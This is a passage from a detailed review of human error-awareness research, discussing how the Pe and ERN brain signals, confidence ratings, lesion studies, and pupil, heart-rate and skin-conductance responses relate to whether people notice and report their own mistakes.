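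On reported errors, the Pe was 4.64 microvolts with the high threshold and 1.43 with the low one (p < .001). Across all errors, it was 2.46 with the high threshold and 0.97 with the low one (p < .01), which is the opposite of what a decision signal should show. The ERN did not change significantly in either comparison.

These results favour the view that the Pe reflects evidence of an error over the view that it reflects the decision to report one, but they do not fit the simplest version of the evidence account. That version predicts no change in the Pe over all errors, yet it fell by more than half. The change in the Pe on reported errors is also too large. Steinhauser and Yeung measured that Pe by subtracting the voltage on correct responses that people did not report as errors, and a lower threshold reduces the average evidence on those responses too. Given the thresholds and sensitivities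 they estimated, the simplest model predicts that the difference would be less than 10% larger with the high threshold, but it was more than three times as large.

Something must therefore have made the whole Pe smaller when people reported errors freely. Steinhauser and Yeung showed that the change was larger for reported errors than for all errors. But the same difference would appear if the whole signal shrank, because a large signal would lose more microvolts than a small one. Alternatively, evidence may stop building up once it reaches the threshold, so that a low threshold cuts the Pe short.

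Two further results support a link between the Pe and the threshold. People whose Pe changed more between the conditions also shifted their threshold more (r = .64, though with 16 people the 95% interval runs from about .2 to .9). The researchers also trained a classifier to tell errors from correct responses using the voltages across the scalp at the time of the Pe. Although the classifier was not trained on people's reports, its output separated reported from unreported errors with an AUROC of 0.62, and correct responses wrongly reported as errors from other correct responses with an AUROC of 0.61. So when people mistakenly thought they had made an error, their brain activity looked slightly more like the activity after a real one.

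The ERN was larger on reported errors than on unreported ones in the high-threshold condition (p < .05), even though it did not change with the threshold. Steinhauser and Yeung think this is because reported and unreported errors tended to be of different kinds. Reported errors took 376 milliseconds on average and unreported ones 436, so many reported errors were probably hasty presses that the brain then started to correct. The conflict between the press and the correction could enlarge the ERN even if the ERN did not contribute to the report.

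In a follow-up, *Error awareness as evidence accumulation*, Steinhauser and Yeung (2012) changed the evidence instead of the threshold by varying how much they pressed people for speed. With less time pressure, errors more often happen because the stimulus is hard to judge, so people should have less evidence that they made one. The Pe was smaller in that condition, and people were worse at reporting their errors.

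### The timing of the Pe and the report

If people report an error when the evidence for it reaches a threshold, a late Pe should mean a late report. Most earlier experiments could not test this because they made people wait before reporting. In *An electrophysiological signal that precisely tracks the emergence of error awareness*, Murphy, Robertson and colleagues (2012) asked participants to press a button when the colour a word named differed from its ink colour, and to hold back when the two matched or the word was a repeat. Participants who noticed they had pressed wrongly were to press a second button as quickly as possible. The 26 people in the final sample reported 71% of their errors.

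The movement people make to report an error produces its own brain activity, which overlaps with the Pe. To deal with this, the researchers used independent component analysis, which splits the EEG into parts that vary independently. For each person, they kept about three parts that had the timing and scalp pattern of the Pe, and left out any that seemed to come from the brain areas that control the right hand.

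On average, the Pe peaked 487 milliseconds after the wrong press, and the report followed at 573 milliseconds. Within each person, reports came later when the Pe came later (average r = .60), so the timing of the Pe accounted for about 36% of the variation in the timing of the report. How quickly people made the error was unrelated to how quickly they reported it.

When the researchers averaged 25 or more errors with similar reporting times, the figure rose from 36% to more than 95%. Averaging removes much of the noise in the EEG, so the single-trial figure probably understates the true link. But they pooled errors from different people before averaging, and people with a later Pe also tended to report later (r = .53), so some of the 95% reflects differences between people.

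In a second study, 14 people did half of the blocks without reporting errors. The researchers used only those blocks and correct responses to decide how to split up the EEG, so activity from reporting movements could not have shaped the result. The timing of the Pe still correlated with the timing of the report in the other blocks (r = .54).

Starting 180 milliseconds after the wrong press, about 400 milliseconds before the average report, the Pe predicted whether a person would report the error. It separated reported from unreported errors with an average AUROC of 0.75 at its best. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers used the best moment for each person and had chosen the parts of the EEG by looking for a positive peak on reported errors. The early start is good evidence that the Pe is not just a reaction to pressing the button to report an error. It is weaker evidence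 that the Pe comes before the person notices the error, because people need time to turn a decision into a movement.

The size of the Pe fits the account less well. If evidence stops building up at a fixed threshold, the peak should be equally high on fast and slow reports. If the threshold varies from trial to trial, slow reports should have higher peaks, because a higher threshold takes longer to reach. Murphy and colleagues instead found lower peaks on slow reports, and found that people with a larger Pe reported their errors faster. They suggest that the strength of the evidence and the moment it starts to build up also vary, but they did not measure either. A threshold that falls over time would also produce lower peaks on slow reports.

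### Graded confidence

Evidence comes in degrees, so the Pe should vary with how sure people are. *Metacognition in Decision Making* (Boldt, 2015), a doctoral thesis, describes an experiment that Boldt and Yeung also published as a paper that year. Sixteen people quickly judged which of two fields contained more dots, 864 times each. After each response, they rated it on a six-point scale from "certainly wrong" to "certainly correct".

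People had made an error on 97.1% of the trials they rated "certainly wrong" and on 1.4% of those they rated "certainly correct". To rate their responses this accurately using only the evidence behind their choices, they would have needed a d' of 3.88 for the dots, but their d' was 2.07. They must therefore have used additional evidence, probably from processing that continued after the response. *Neural evidence accumulation persists after choice to inform metacognitive judgments* (Murphy, Robertson and colleagues, 2015) reached a similar conclusion from EEG recordings.

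The Pe was largest on trials rated "certainly wrong" and shrank as confidence rose. However, an average cannot show whether the Pe is graded on individual trials, a limit that also applies to the ERN on unreported errors. An all-or-nothing Pe would give the same pattern if it occurred on most "certainly wrong" trials, some "maybe correct" trials and hardly any "certainly correct" ones.

Boldt tried to rule this out by looking at single trials. A classifier was trained to separate errors from an equal number of correct responses, and it had an AUROC of 0.71 on trials not used in training. Boldt then applied it to the remaining correct responses, about 553 per person, and sorted them into five groups by the size of the Pe. Confidence was lower in the groups with a larger Pe (p = .01). When Boldt kept only the responses that people had also rated as correct, this effect was not quite significant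 in the period used to train the classifier (p = .07) but was significant in the following 100 milliseconds (p = .03). A classifier trained at the time of the ERN did not significantly predict confidence on correct responses.

This shows that the link with confidence does not come only from responses people judged to be wrong. It does not fully exclude an all-or-none signal, which could occur on some correct responses and lower the rating from "certainly" to "maybe correct". To tell an all-or-none signal from a graded one, researchers would need to look at the distribution of the Pe at middle levels of confidence. The values there should form two clusters if the signal is all-or-none and one if it is graded, but single-trial EEG may be too noisy to show the difference.

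A more serious challenge comes from the way researchers measure the Pe. EEG voltages drift, so researchers subtract the voltage in a short baseline period from the rest of the recording. Suppose the voltage just before a response is 4 microvolts on confident trials and 2 on doubtful ones, and rises to 5 on both after the response. Subtracting the baseline leaves 1 microvolt on confident trials and 3 on doubtful ones, so the doubtful trials seem to have a larger Pe even though the voltage after the response was the same.

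Ko, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found this kind of difference in *Neural correlates of confidence during decision formation in a perceptual judgment task*. Before the response, the voltage was larger on trials where people were more confident. After the response, the researchers found a signal related to confidence only when they used a baseline from just before the response.

Steinhauser and Yeung, Murphy and colleagues, and Boldt all used baselines from before the response. Boldt repeated the analysis with a baseline from before the dots appeared, and the Pe still shrank as confidence rose (p < .001). The baseline therefore cannot explain that result, and it remains unclear why Ko and colleagues found nothing similar. The baseline probably did not affect the timing result from Murphy and colleagues either, since subtracting a constant from a recording changes the height of a peak but not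 when it occurs. It is less clear how much the baseline affected the sizes that Steinhauser and Yeung measured.

### What would show two separate signals

The worked example shows that a single error signal with a high threshold for reporting can also appear on errors that people don't report. Researchers often take a signal on unreported errors as a sign that the brain has a second error detector whose output people cannot report, but they need other evidence to support that conclusion.

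One test is to make people as willing as possible to report errors. If there is only one signal, its average on unreported errors should fall towards its level on correct responses, as it does in the table. If there is also a detector that people have no access to, it should keep responding to unreported errors however low the threshold is. Steinhauser and Yeung's experiment was not suited to this test because each person left only about 15 errors unreported in the low-threshold condition.

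Another approach is to compare trials with the same confidence rating. If the brain signal still separates errors from correct responses among trials that a person rated "probably correct", it contains information that the rating leaves out. This alone would not prove that there are two detectors. A six-point scale is coarse, and people may use it inconsistently, so the rating could leave out some of the evidence even if there is only one detector.

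The strongest evidence that the ERN and the Pe reflect different evidence about an error would be a change in the task that strengthens one and weakens the other. A change that affects only one of them, as the incentives did with the Pe, is less convincing because the other may be a less sensitive measure. In the experiment by Steinhauser and Yeung, the ERN and the Pe on the same error correlated at only about .30, but noise in single-trial measurements would weaken the correlation even if both came from one process. Errors that produce a Pe without an ERN are harder to explain by noise.

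In 2013, Charles and colleagues proposed that the brain has an all-or-none conscious error signal and a separate, graded, unconscious system for confidence. They based this on an experiment in which they hid some stimuli from awareness by showing another image straight afterwards. People could judge their own accuracy better than chance even when they said they had not seen the stimulus, but error-related brain activity appeared only when they had seen it. Boldt then built a computer model with a single build-up of evidence, and it reproduced how people's judgements improved when they had seen the stimulus. The judgements therefore do not require two systems, although this does not show that the brain has only one.

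### Using the Pe in place of a report

Klein and colleagues asked in 2013 whether researchers might one day infer error awareness from the Pe without asking people to report it. This would avoid the extra button press and the differences in how readily people report errors. They considered the classification results of Murphy and colleagues a promising step, but noted that researchers still need reports to measure the Pe accurately. The timing of the Pe varies with when people notice the error, so averaging trials aligned to the error blurs it. A group of patients who notice their errors at more variable times would appear to have a smaller Pe even if they noticed just as many.

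Using the Pe to check a person's report is also circular, because Murphy and colleagues counted a classification as right when it matched the report. Suppose a later experiment finds a large Pe after an error that the person denies noticing. The reason to think the person noticed it is that people with a large Pe in earlier experiments usually reported an error. But those experiments counted every disagreement between the Pe and the report as a failure of the Pe. Researchers can therefore use the Pe to estimate what people would have reported, but its record of matching reports cannot show that a report is wrong.

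Even predicting whether people will report an error from the Pe requires taking their threshold into account. In Steinhauser and Yeung's experiment, errors that people reported under the low threshold had an average Pe of 1.43 microvolts. Errors under the high threshold had an average Pe of 2.46 microvolts, although people left more than half of them unreported. The same Pe cut-off therefore would not predict reports in both conditions.

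Asking people about their errors may also change the Pe. Dumsky and colleagues cite evidence that it is generally larger when people have to report errors than when they do not, and the second study by Murphy and colleagues fits this. People reported 76.7% of their errors when asked, and the reported errors averaged 4.17 microvolts at the time of the Pe. If people noticed just as many errors when nobody asked, and unnoticed errors produced no voltage, the average in the blocks without reports should have been about 3.2 microvolts, but it was 2.22. Part of the gap may come from the movement people make to report an error, which adds its own activity to the raw recording.

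A Pe can also follow a correct response. In *Right but Still Lousy*, Löschner and Steinhauser (2025) gave people a multi-stage task whose outcome depended on every stage and became clear only at the last. A Pe appeared when the final response was correct but the overall outcome was bad. A classifier trained on this Pe also recognised the Pe after ordinary errors, which suggests that the two are similar. The review *Metacognition in human decision-making* (2012) mentions evidence that the Pe is a variant of the P3, a positive voltage that researchers also study outside error tasks. A large Pe may therefore mean that something went wrong, but not necessarily that the person thinks their last response was an error.

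One way to avoid the circularity is to test the Pe against something other than reports. Steinhauser and Yeung, like Boldt, trained their classifiers on whether responses were correct, so their results show that the signal contains evidence of errors. *Confidence predicts speed-accuracy tradeoff for subsequent decisions* (2019) links the Pe to how much evidence people gather before their next decision. The researchers reasoned that brain signals might reflect the confidence that guides behaviour more accurately than people's ratings do. In *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making* (2019), a classifier trained to tell high from low confidence also predicted when people would choose to see more information before giving a final answer.

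These results make it more likely that the brain uses the evidence behind the Pe. They do not show that people are aware of that evidence, since people may become more cautious after an error without noticing that they made one. Researchers still describe the Pe both as a likely sign of conscious awareness of an error and as a marker of accumulating evidence, as *Single‐Trial Relationships Between the Error‐Related Negativity, Pe, Error‐Related Pupillary Dilation Response* (2026) does. The threshold account separates the two, because evidence can accumulate without reaching the level a person needs to report an error.

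## Errors reported without the early brain signal

If people noticed their errors because of the ERN, nobody could report an error that had produced no ERN. Researchers have tested this by studying patients whose brain damage disturbs the ERN, and by hiding the stimulus so that the brain cannot work out the correct response. Hiding the stimulus should remove the ERN because all the main theories of the ERN involve the correct response.

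### What the ERN might compute

According to the oldest theory, the ERN is a mismatch signal. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it keeps a copy. It also continues processing the stimulus after the response and forms a better estimate of what the response should have been. If the copy and the estimate differ, an ERN follows. This theory fits hasty errors in easy tasks, where the person presses a key just before the right answer becomes available.

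A second theory explains the ERN without a comparison. After a hasty press, continued processing activates the correct response while the wrong one is still active, and the ERN reflects the conflict between them. Computer models of this theory measure conflict by multiplying the two responses' activation levels. If the wrong response is at 0.8 and the correct one rises to 0.6, the conflict is 0.48. If the correct response stays at 0, the conflict is 0, however active the wrong response is.

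According to a third theory, the ERN is a prediction error. The brain learns how well each combination of stimulus and response usually turns out, and the ERN occurs when things look worse than expected. Suppose a left press is correct for the letter H and wrong for S. The brain can't tell that a left press was a bad choice until it knows which letter appeared.

Dumsky and colleagues point out that all three theories require the brain to represent the correct response. The prediction-error theory may be an exception, because someone could learn that a response always fails in a certain situation without knowing which response would have succeeded.

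### Knowing that a response was wrong but not what was right

Di Gregorio, Maier and Steinhauser (2018), in *Errors can elicit an error positivity*, created exactly this situation. Dumsky and colleagues later repeated their experiment and asked people to report their errors. Participants had three keys, each of which stood for two letters. For one person, the first key might stand for P and W, the second for M and V, and the third for X and K. Each trial in the later version had five steps:

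1. A cross appeared for 350 milliseconds.
2. A row of seven letters replaced it, such as MMMPMMM. The person had to press the key for the middle letter (the target) and ignore the identical letters on either side (the flankers).
3. After 133 or 250 milliseconds, a jumble of letter fragments covered the target. On a third of trials, the jumble was there from the start and no target ever appeared.
4. The flankers stayed on the screen until the person pressed a key.
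5. A question mark appeared 700 milliseconds later, and the person answered "correct", "error" or "unsure" with the other hand, without a time limit.

The target and the flankers never belonged to the same key, and the researchers told participants that pressing the flankers' key was always an error. Participants were to guess when they could not identify the target. If the row contains only Ms around a jumble, a participant who presses the second key, which is the key for M, has certainly made an error but cannot know whether the first or the third key was right. Participants who press the first or third key instead have, as far as they can tell, an even chance of being right.

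Di Gregorio and colleagues found a clear Pe but no ERN when people pressed the flankers' key on trials without a target. A pattern analysis indicated that this Pe came from the same brain activity as the Pe after errors with a visible target. The researchers had not asked people to report their errors, so they could not show that people had noticed them.

Dumsky and colleagues wanted at least 20 people who could report these errors, and had to test 33 to find them. Detection rates seemed to form two clusters, so the researchers divided the group at 40%. The main results come from the 21 people above that rate and exclude the 12 below it.

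Without a target, these 21 people reported 81.6% of their flanker errors, about the same share as when the target was visible (84.0%). They answered "unsure" after 93.0% of their other guesses and "error" after 2.9%, so their reports closely followed the logic of the task. Although they knew that the flankers' key was always wrong, they pressed it on 31.4% of the trials without a target, close to the one in three expected from random pressing. These presses were also faster than the other guesses (513 compared with 549 milliseconds). Many were therefore probably slips that people made before applying the rule.

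After the flanker errors that people reported, the early voltage differed from that on correct responses by only −0.08 microvolts (p = .749), while the Pe was 2.43 microvolts (p < .001).

### How firmly the recordings exclude an ERN

It is less certain that the ERN was absent than that the Pe was present. On trials without a target, the ERN measured −0.08 microvolts, with a 95% interval from about −0.6 to 0.4. This excludes an ERN as large as the one after flanker errors when the target was visible for 250 milliseconds (−1.88 microvolts). But when the target was visible for 133 milliseconds, the ERN was only −0.69 microvolts, which did not differ significantly from the ERN on trials without a target in a direct comparison (p = .214).

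The result also depends on which correct responses are used for comparison. Trials without a target have no correct responses, so Dumsky and colleagues used correct responses from the 133-millisecond trials. The early voltage was significantly more negative after flanker errors than after correct responses in the 250-millisecond trials (−0.55 microvolts, p = .011). The researchers attribute this to a difference between the two sets of correct responses, but that difference was not quite significant (p = .080).

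Comparing flanker errors with other guesses on trials without a target avoids this problem, because the displays were of the same kind. The early voltage was nearly identical after both (p = .923), but the Pe was larger after flanker errors (2.43 compared with 1.54 microvolts, p = .026). This comparison could not have detected an ERN that was equally large after every guess, but it should have detected one that grew with the probability of an error, as the Pe seemed to.

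A separate check for an ERN with unusual timing was inconclusive, with an interval from about −1.4 to 0.4 microvolts. The test of whether hiding the target affected the ERN and the Pe differently also narrowly missed significance (p = .054). The best support for the result is the 2018 experiment, which found the same pattern in other people, although the two research teams overlapped.

The 12 people who rarely reported these errors were about as good as the others at reporting errors with a visible target. Their Pe was smaller across all errors, reported or not, which a higher reporting threshold should not cause. They may have failed to notice which key they had pressed, or not used the rule about flankers. Dumsky and colleagues suggest that they relied more on knowing the correct response, in which case the process behind the ERN might have contributed to their reports. Leaving them out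 does not undermine the claim that people can report errors without an ERN, but it limits how far the finding applies to people in general.

### Error judgements about unseen numbers

Charles, Van Opstal and colleagues (2013), in *Distinct brain mechanisms for conscious versus subliminal error detection*, also hid the stimulus, but gave people no rule for working out that they had made an error. They flashed a 1, 4, 6 or 9 for 16 milliseconds. Letters appeared around the same spot 16 to 100 milliseconds after the number first appeared, to make it harder to see. People pressed one key for numbers below 5 and another for numbers above 5. They then said whether they had seen a number and whether their response had been right.

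In a pilot study, most people answered "error" whenever they had not seen the number. So the researchers reminded participants that even a blind guess is right half the time, and asked them to guess whether they had been right. Participants who reported an error on an unseen trial were therefore often guessing, whereas people in the flanker task could answer "unsure".

Two experiments each used data from 13 people. In the first, an unpleasant sound followed any response slower than 550 milliseconds, while the second had no deadline. In both, there was an ERN when people had seen the number (p = .005 in each) but none when they had not seen it (p = .59 and .98). The numbers people saw had usually stayed uncovered for longer, so the researchers also compared seen and unseen trials in the first experiment where the number was covered after the same 50-millisecond delay. Again, there was an ERN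 on seen trials (p = .015) but none on unseen ones (p = .29).

Even so, people's judgements of their own accuracy were better than chance on unseen trials with delays of 33 or 50 milliseconds. Charles and colleagues found no ERN even when they analysed only the unseen trials on which these judgements were right.

In the first experiment, people were right about unseen numbers only half the time. If their presses were unrelated to the numbers, they could not have judged which presses were wrong from how clear the number felt. They must have kept gathering information about the number after the press and compared it with the key they had chosen. This is much like the comparison that the ERN reflects under the mismatch theory. It may have happened too late, or at too variable a time, to show up as an ERN, since people did not give their judgement until at least half a second after the press.

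The brain may also have produced a weak early signal that the EEG missed. In the second experiment, the researchers also recorded the brain's magnetic field. On unseen trials, the field differed between errors and correct responses within 65 milliseconds of the press, and they traced part of this difference to the anterior cingulate cortex. With 13 people, the EEG could easily have missed a small ERN. In earlier experiments with hidden stimuli, Pavone and colleagues reported an ERN in 2009, but Woodman found none in 2010. Charles and colleagues suspect that the difference reported in 2009 had already begun before the response.

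They describe the ERN as all-or-none because it depended on whether people saw the number. But on seen trials, the ERN grew as the delay increased (p = .04), which fits a graded signal better. Even at the same delay, the brain can process some flashes better than others, and people are probably more likely to say they saw those. Sorting trials into "seen" and "unseen" could therefore make a graded signal look all-or-none.

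### Missing the stimulus or missing the movement

In the 2001 antisaccade experiment, unreported errors did produce an ERN. Charles and colleagues see no contradiction, because people in that task saw the flash and knew where they were supposed to look, but failed to notice their own eye movement. In the number task, people knew which key they had pressed but not which key was right.

To explain both results, they use a model in which two processes gather evidence about the stimulus in parallel, one fast, noisy and unconscious, and the other slower and conscious. Whichever reaches its threshold first triggers the response. Under time pressure, the fast process often triggers a wrong press, and the slow one then arrives at the response the person intended. The difference between the two responses produces the ERN. If the person never sees the stimulus, the slow process doesn't reach its threshold,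 so there is no intended response to compare with the press.

Stanislas Dehaene, who worked on the number experiments, proposes in *The Error-Related Negativity, Self-Monitoring, and Consciousness* (2018) that the anterior cingulate cortex compares an unconscious representation of the ongoing action with a conscious representation of the intended one. On this account, an ERN can follow an eye movement that the person doesn't notice. It should not follow an error on a flanker trial without a target, even if the person knows they made an error, because they have no particular correct response in mind.

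Charles (2014) tested part of this idea by training classifiers on EEG and magnetic recordings. The classifiers could identify the key a person had pressed whether or not the person had seen the number, but they could identify the correct key, and whether the press was right, only when the person had seen it. This supports the view that the ERN needs a representation of the correct response. It does not show that the representation has to be conscious, because an unconscious one might be too weak for the classifiers to detect.

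The betting experiment by Shalgi and Deouell is harder to reconcile with Dehaene's account. People could see the objects clearly and usually knew what to do, so the account predicts a clear ERN even for errors they confidently denied, but those errors did not produce one. Charles and colleagues take the result as evidence that the ERN depends on how strongly the person represents the correct response. People may have briefly misremembered the rule, but the account becomes very hard to test if researchers infer from a missing ERN that the person represented the correct response weakly. They would need to measure separately what the person believed the correct response was.

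### Patients with damage to the cingulate cortex

People usually know the right response when they make a slip, so we learn little from hidden stimuli about how they notice ordinary slips. In *Impaired rapid error monitoring but intact error signaling*, Maier, Di Gregorio and colleagues (2015) tested seven men with damage to the front (rostral) part of the anterior cingulate cortex and to neighbouring areas. The comparison groups were seven men with brain damage outside the frontal lobes and seven healthy men.

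The men pressed a key to show which way an arrow pointed, ignoring arrows above and below it. Half a second later, a question mark appeared and they said "giusto" (right) or "sbagliato" (wrong). Each man did 512 trials. The researchers analysed errors on trials where the surrounding arrows pointed the other way, because the men made few errors on the rest.

In the men with cingulate damage, the early voltage was only 1.79 microvolts more negative after errors than after correct responses, compared with 9.62 microvolts in the healthy men and 10.6 in the men with other brain damage. But all three groups were very good at telling their errors from their correct responses. Their A′, which estimates the area under the same kind of curve as the AUROC, was about 0.98 for both patient groups and 0.99 for the healthy men. The Pe did not differ significantly between the groups.

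The patients with cingulate damage still had a negative voltage after errors, at −3.67 microvolts, which was not significantly different from the −4.39 in the healthy men. The main change was after correct responses, where the voltage was −1.89 microvolts in the patients and +5.23 in the healthy men. The patients' early signal was therefore similar after errors and correct responses, so it carried much less information about which responses were wrong. If their reports had depended on this signal, they should have called many correct responses errors or missed many of their errors, and they did neither.

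There were only seven patients, and the 95% interval around their remaining difference runs from about −4.2 to 0.7 microvolts, so a smaller but still useful signal could have survived. The errors were also so easy to judge that a mild impairment might not have shown. Still, the patients reported their errors almost perfectly despite such a reduced signal, which is strong evidence that people don't need a normal ERN to notice ordinary slips.

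The men with cingulate damage made more errors after an error than after a correct response, although they slowed down about as much as the others. Their error rate was 1.8 percentage points higher after an error, while it was 3.7 points lower in the healthy men and 3.5 points lower in the men with other brain damage. Maier and colleagues infer that the process behind the ERN helps people adjust their behaviour, but the damage could have impaired that process and the adjustment separately. *Error‐Related Brain Activity Indicates Immediate Auto‐Cancellation of Action Slips* (Pfister, 2025) also links early error activity to controlling actions, in this case to automatically cancelling the wrong one.

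Damage to the thalamus has given a different result. *Altered Error Processing following Vascular Thalamic Damage* compared six patients with 28 healthy people on an antisaccade task. The patients had a smaller ERN and noticed fewer of their errors. The researchers suggest that early error processing may contribute to awareness. But the thalamus passes copies of eye-movement commands to the frontal cortex, and losing those copies could reduce both the ERN and the reports, because noticing a wrong eye movement requires some information about where the eyes went. Other studies have found that damage to the outer part of the prefrontal cortex can also impair both. Maier and colleagues raise the possibility that this damage disturbs the internal correction of errors, on which both the ERN and error reports may depend.

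### Two systems, or one with several sources of evidence

Di Gregorio et al. and Dumsky et al. conclude that the ERN and the Pe come from two independent systems. Either signal can occur without the other. *Detecting and correcting partial errors* notes, for example, that wrong responses that people stop in time produce an ERN but no Pe.

An ERN without a Pe is consistent with a single chain of events, because a weak ERN could die out before it led to a Pe. In *Cascade of Neural Events Leading from Error Commission to Subsequent Awareness*, Dhar, Wiersema and Pourtois (2011) recorded brain activity in 14 adults who had to hold back some of their responses. Reported errors produced an ERN followed by a Pe, while unreported errors produced no Pe. A Pe without an ERN is much harder to explain with a single chain, so the case for two systems depends heavily on the trials without a target.

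A defender of a single system can reply that those trials are unusual. Participants knew from the instructions that the flankers' key was always wrong, so they could infer their error from that rule. This might produce a Pe without the process that detects ordinary slips. The Pe that Löschner and Steinhauser found after correct responses with a bad overall outcome fits this reply, because it also seems to reflect an inference about the outcome. The patients with cingulate damage are stronger evidence for two systems in this respect, since they could see the arrows and needed no special rule, but they still produced an early negative voltage.

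The defender can also accept that people sometimes report errors without an ERN and still hold that the process behind the ERN contributes to most reports. *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?* (2020) raises the possibility that this process triggers awareness, with a larger ERN making awareness more likely. *Early correlates of error-related brain activity predict subjective timing of error awareness* reports a correlation between early activity and when people feel they noticed an error, but both could depend on the same earlier process. Dumsky and colleagues accept that the ERN may contribute to error reports in some tasks. Their results show only that it is not necessary, which is a weaker claim than that error reports are independent of it.

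If several kinds of evidence feed into one decision, an error should provide more evidence when the target is visible, because people can then use both the correct response and the rule about flankers. The Pe should also be larger, but Dumsky and colleagues found almost no difference in its size (p = .988). This favours separate systems unless evidence stops building up once it reaches the reporting threshold. In that case, the extra evidence would make people report the error sooner without making the Pe larger. The experiment could not test this because everyone had to wait 700 milliseconds before answering. A version that let people report errors immediately could show whether they do so faster when they also know the correct response.

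## Pupil, heart rate and skin conductance after unreported errors

Errors can slow the heart, widen the pupils and make the hands sweat. The autonomic nervous system controls these responses without deliberate effort, so researchers have used them to look for signs that the body registers errors the person misses. In most experiments, the responses are much weaker after unreported errors than after reported ones, and some are undetectable.

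### What the three measures record

Electrodes detect the electrical spike of each heartbeat, and the time between two spikes gives the heart rate. The heart beats roughly once a second, so a change in rate takes a beat or two to show. Breathing also speeds and slows the heart. In *Multimodal decoding of error processing in a virtual reality flight simulation*, Wimmer, Weidinger and colleagues (2024) had 19 people steer a virtual glider. The simulation sometimes turned the glider or moved its target. Pupil size identified these individual errors better than chance, but heart rate was unusable because it varied with breathing. Since the simulation caused the errors, the result shows how well each measure works on single events, but not whether people notice their own slips.

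Researchers measure skin conductance by placing two electrodes on the fingers and recording how easily a small current passes between them. The response usually starts one to three seconds after an event and lasts several seconds, so in a fast task it overlaps with the next few trials.

The pupil reacts faster than the skin, and cameras can record it hundreds of times a second. Researchers often treat pupil size as an indirect sign of activity in the locus coeruleus, a small cluster of brainstem cells that supplies much of the brain with noradrenaline, a chemical involved in alertness. Other brain systems also affect the pupil.

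None of these measures responds only to errors. According to the review *What can ANS signals tell us about motor learning*, mental arithmetic and memory tasks widen the pupils and raise the heart rate, while rare events widen the pupils, increase skin conductance and slow the heart. Errors are usually rare and take effort to correct, so either factor could contribute to the responses that follow them. The stimulus can also affect pupil size. In *A closer look at cognitive control*, Rondeel, van Steenbergen and colleagues (2015) found that people's pupils widened more when they named the ink colour of a word with a conflicting meaning, such as "blue" printed in orange, than when the word and colour matched.

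Pupils also constrict in brighter light, and a pupil filmed from the side looks narrower than it is. Wimmer and colleagues had to correct for the effect of viewing angle because the measured size changed as people looked left and right. Both effects matter in the antisaccade task because it uses a white circle and sideways eye movements.

### Heart rate and pupils in the antisaccade task

In the first of their two antisaccade experiments, Wessel and colleagues recorded EEG, heart rate and pupil size from 17 people. Each trial lasted six to seven seconds, long enough for slow responses to develop. Between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds after the eye movement, the heart slowed more on reported errors than on correct trials (t = 3.12, p < .05). It slowed slightly less on unreported errors than on correct trials, but the difference was not significant.

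The question about accuracy appeared about 1.3 seconds after a typical error, so most of this period came before people pressed a button. They also had to press one whatever their answer. Reporting is therefore unlikely to have caused the slowing.

The pupil results needed more correction because the eyes move towards the white circle during an error, and the extra light could make the pupils constrict. The eyes moved further in reported errors than in unreported ones, so the constriction could differ between them. For each person and each of 3,500 time points in a trial, Wessel and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted pupil size from when the eyes moved, how far they moved, the product of the two, and squared terms. They then analysed only the part of pupil size that the regression did not predict.

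This correction removed most of the light reflex, but it may also have removed some of the effect being studied. If larger errors are easier to notice and noticing an error widens the pupils, some of that widening will vary with the size of the movement, and the regression will subtract it.

After the correction, the pupils were wider on reported errors than on unreported ones during parts of the period from 1.6 to 2.8 seconds after the circle appeared, and continuously from about 2.9 seconds. Pupil size also differed between 200 and 300 milliseconds, which is too early to be a reaction to the error. The eyes typically started moving about 190 milliseconds after the circle appeared, and Harsay, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *Error blindness and motivational significance*, note that even the light reflex takes more than 200 milliseconds to begin. The early difference must have another cause,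 such as the person's state before the error, the changing angle of the eyes, or chance.

Between the early and later differences, the average curve for unreported errors shows a large widening of the pupils. Almost all of it came from one participant, so it doesn't show that pupils generally widen after unnoticed errors. If one person's pupils widen by 1.7 millimetres and nobody else's change, the average over 17 people rises by 0.1 millimetres.

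### Skin conductance in a word task

O'Connell, Dockree and colleagues (2007), in *The role of cingulate cortex in the detection of errors*, tested 19 people on the word task that Dali and colleagues later used. People pressed a button for each word but had to hold back on one in nine, either because it repeated the previous word or because its ink colour did not match its meaning. They used a second button to report wrong presses. To keep them from rushing, the researchers asked them to time each press to the moment the word disappeared.

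People wrongly pressed on about 31% of the words where they should have held back, and reported 76% of these errors. Twelve people made at least 20 reported and 20 unreported errors, enough for an EEG analysis. The ERN was −2.7 microvolts on reported errors and −2.9 on unreported ones (p = .87), and both were significantly larger than the −1.9 after correct presses. The Pe was 4.9 microvolts on reported errors but 0.5 on unreported ones, which was not significantly different from the 0.1 after correct presses.

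Skin conductance showed the same pattern as the Pe, rising by 0.243 microsiemens after reported errors and 0.080 after unreported ones (p < .01). O'Connell and colleagues took the small response to unreported errors as confirmation that people had not noticed them. They used skin conductance to support the reports, not to show that the body had detected something the reports left out.

But skin conductance also rose by 0.203 microsiemens when people correctly held back, which was not significantly different from the rise after reported errors. The response may therefore reflect recognising one of the rare words that required holding back, whether or not the person did so. The extra button press also cannot explain most of the response after reported errors, because people did not make that press when they correctly held back.

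On many unreported errors, the person may never have recognised that they had to hold back. People reported 82% of their errors on words with the wrong ink colour but only 68% on repeated words, which they could recognise only by remembering the previous word. Unreported errors were also slower than reported ones (676 compared with 593 milliseconds), and O'Connell and colleagues suggest that they followed lapses of attention. Many would then be what Shalgi and Deouell call mistakes rather than slips, and the body would have had little to react to. The larger ERN suggests that some were slips.

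It is also unclear whether 0.080 microsiemens is a response to the error. The measure was the rise from a low point to the highest point in a window of several seconds. Random fluctuations also produce some rise, and the paper gives no comparable figure for ordinary words. Alternatively, people may have noticed a third of these errors without pressing the second button. If those errors produced a full response and the others produced none, the average would be about 0.08.

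### Later pupil studies

Harsay and colleagues measured the pupils of 23 people who did the antisaccade task in a brain scanner. Participants judged every eye movement by pressing one of two buttons, so both reported and unreported errors involved a button press. On reported errors, pupil size rose from 0.2% to 0.8% above each person's average over the whole task. On unreported errors, it barely changed, going from 1.6% to 1.5% above that average.

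The pupils therefore widened only on reported errors but were larger on unreported errors both before and after the mistake. Subtracting the earlier size would show a stronger response on reported errors, while comparing only the sizes afterwards would show a stronger response on unreported ones. The evidence for the widening is weak because the p value of about .04 comes from a one-tailed test, and a two-tailed test would give about .09. Harsay and colleagues call the results exploratory because they thought of most of the pupil analyses after collecting the data.

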